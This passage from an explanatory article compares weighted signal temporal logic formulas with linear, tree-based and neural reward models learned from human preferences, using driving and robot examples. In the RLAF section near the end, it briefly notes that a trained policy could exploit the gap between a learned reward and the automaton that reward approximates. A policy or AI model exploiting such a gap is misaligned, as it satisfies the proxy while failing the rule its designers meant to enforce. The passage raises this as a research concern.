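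The learner enforces a wrong formula as strictly as a right one. Suppose an expert means to require a stop of 3 seconds but types 30. The learner then treats every normal stop as a violation. If it shows the passenger a 5-second stop and a 30-second stop, she will choose the shorter one, but no weights can reproduce her choice. Many such answers would reveal the mistake. But if the learner follows the safer practice of showing only trajectories that satisfy the formula, she sees only stops of 30 seconds or more, and her answers never reveal it. People can correct a bad assumption in a reward model by answering more questions, whereas someone has to notice a mistake in a formula and edit it.

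### Remembering what has already happened

Many reward models score each step separately and add up the results, so they can't express a rule about the order of events. For example, the robot that has to dry off between water and recharging may follow the route "water, dryer, recharge" but not "dryer, water, recharge". If water, dryer and recharge have rewards *a*, *b* and *c*, both routes score *a* + *b* + *c*, whatever the values. Temporal operators and automata can easily express the required order.

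But this limitation applies only to reward models that score each step separately and add up the scores, not to all reward models. An engineer could add a feature that records whether the robot is wet, and the model could then give a low reward for recharging while wet. The engineer would first have to know that wetness matters, which is a large part of writing the rule.

A neural network can also take the history directly as input. Robometer scores each moment in a recording using earlier frames as well as the current one, so its reward can depend on what has already happened. But it uses only eight frames at a time, which in a one-minute recording is about one every 8.6 seconds. Whether a trajectory satisfies a rule such as "stop completely for 3 seconds" could depend entirely on what happened between two frames. An STL monitor checks every recorded sample, so it catches anything that its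 predicates measure and the sampling rate can capture.

### Are there really fewer numbers to learn?

A weighted formula has far fewer parameters than a neural network, but it can still have many. In the stop-sign rule, three temporal operators cover the whole recording, and each has one weight per sample. A 50-sample recording therefore requires 150 weights, plus four for the two "and"s. The linear reward model used as a baseline in the driving study needed only a handful of weights, one for each frequency band and one for robustness.

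Having fewer weights doesn't guarantee better predictions either. In the Formula 1 test by Karagulle and colleagues, the smaller formula overfitted most. With non-finishers included, it ordered 90.2% of the training pairs correctly but only 64.74% of the pairs in the next race. Weights from random sampling averaged 78.9% on those next-race pairs, so searching harder for the best fit made the predictions worse.

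Pre-training makes the two approaches even harder to compare. A large reward model has billions of parameters, but most of what they encode comes from other data, so the model may need few new preference labels to adapt to a task. A formula similarly starts with knowledge from the expert who writes it.

### Which model is easier to read?

A formula is easy to read and check. A passenger can understand "the gap is always at least 2 m" without knowing how the learner works, and a regulator can argue about whether 2 m is enough. A neural reward model contains no such readable rule, so researchers have to find its blind spots by testing it, as happened with the drawers.

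Learned weights are easier to interpret in a linear reward model than in weighted STL. If the gap has a weight of 0.5 in a linear model, each extra metre adds 0.5 to the score. In weighted STL, the same extra metre may add a lot or nothing, and larger weights can be misleading, as shown earlier. An expert who wants both a readable rule and readable preferences could keep the formula unweighted and learn a linear reward for the rides that satisfy it.

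### What a minimum ignores and a sum trades away

Weighted robustness and a linear reward also suit different people. All the following rides satisfy the formula "the gap is always at least 2 m, and the speed is always at most 12 m/s". The last two columns use equal weights.

| Ride | Gap margin | Speed margin | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| H | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| J | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

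J ranks first by the minimum of its margins and last by their sum. If its speed margin rose from 2 to 10, the minimum would still be 2, because its gap margin is 2, but the sum would rise to 12.

Changing the weights doesn't remove this difference. Suppose a passenger accepts a small margin on one condition if the margin on the other is large, so she prefers both G and H to J. With a minimum, G beats J only if the speed weight is more than twice the gap weight, and H beats J only if the gap weight is more than twice the speed weight. These can't both be true, so no weights reproduce both preferences, whereas a sum reproduces them with equal weights.

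Another passenger might want a balanced ride and prefer J to both G and H. Taking the minimum with equal weights reproduces these preferences. With a sum, J beats G only if the speed weight is more than twice the gap weight, and J beats H only if the gap weight is more than twice the speed weight, so no weights satisfy both conditions.

Neither model is more expressive than the other in this example, and an expert who picks one makes an assumption about the passenger. Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" lets weighted STL express the first passenger's taste, and a neural network can learn either taste, but both solutions require more answers.

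### Turning the result into behavior

Engineers routinely train robots with learned rewards, so Karagulle and colleagues overstate the difference when they say that an STL formula can be used directly in a planner but that it is unclear how to use generic preference models in control design. In the drawer experiment, for example, each training run took 5,040 attempts (40 rounds of 126), but afterwards the robot can act without solving a new planning problem each time. A planner based on a formula needs no such training but may take minutes to find each trajectory.

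The formula's advantage is that the planner can guarantee its plan satisfies the rule. This doesn't need weights either, since a planner can require an ordinary STL formula to hold and maximize any reward it can handle among the trajectories that satisfy it. If that reward is linear in the car's positions and speeds, the problem is still a mixed-integer linear program.

### Designs in between

Reward trees still add up points, but they make the model readable. A reward tree is a decision tree that tests simple conditions at the current moment and assigns a reward at the end of each branch, so anyone can trace which conditions led to a given reward. For example, it could give −10 if the gap is below 2 m, −1 if the gap is large enough but the speed is above 12 m/s, and +1 otherwise. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents such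 trees as a compromise between linear models, which can't express much, and neural networks, which people can't read.

*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) builds reward trees from comparisons in four stages. The learner estimates a total score for each trajectory from the person's preferences, works out the reward for each branch, adds new questions to the tree, and then prunes it. The learner chooses the thresholds in these questions itself, whereas weighted STL methods need them in advance. This would help an expert who knows that a gap matters but not how large it should be.

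However, the thresholds aren't hard limits. Under the example tree, a ten-moment ride that comes too close once and is otherwise fine scores 9 − 10 = −1. A ride that never comes too close but is slightly too fast throughout scores −10, so the dangerous ride ranks higher. The tree also doesn't account for earlier events unless someone adds a feature for them.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) reports compact reward trees that matched the intended behavior in four environments. It also reports failures: some trees rewarded something that only tended to accompany good behavior, and in other cases the reward settled too early in training. The researchers could investigate these problems by reading the trees.

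Other designs add memory so that the reward can depend on history. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) learns such rewards from labels for whole trajectories instead of comparisons. REMAP, described earlier, learns reward machines from comparisons and needs a teacher who can check a proposed machine.

*RLAF* (2025) goes in the opposite direction, using a prewritten automaton instead of a person to decide which of two trajectories is better. It then learns a reward function from these comparisons. The aim is to avoid rewards that arrive too rarely for a robot to learn from, a common problem when the only reward comes from completing the whole task. But the learned reward only approximates the automaton, so a policy could exploit the difference. Checking the finished policy's behavior against the automaton would be a sensible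 precaution.

| Design | What someone must supply besides comparisons | Memory of earlier events | Can it rank a violation above a lawful ride? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL | The formula, including thresholds | Yes, for events in the formula | No |
| Linear reward | Features | Only through the features | Yes |
| Reward tree | Features | Only through the features | Yes |
| Neural reward model | Usually a large set of other data | Depends on how much it reads | Yes |
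| Unweighted formula first, then any reward model | The formula and whatever the reward model needs | Yes, for the rule | No |

The last design is the natural alternative to weighted STL because it offers the same protection without requiring the passenger's preferences to be modeled as a minimum. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the two, or to compare weighted STL with a neural reward model using preference answers from the same people.
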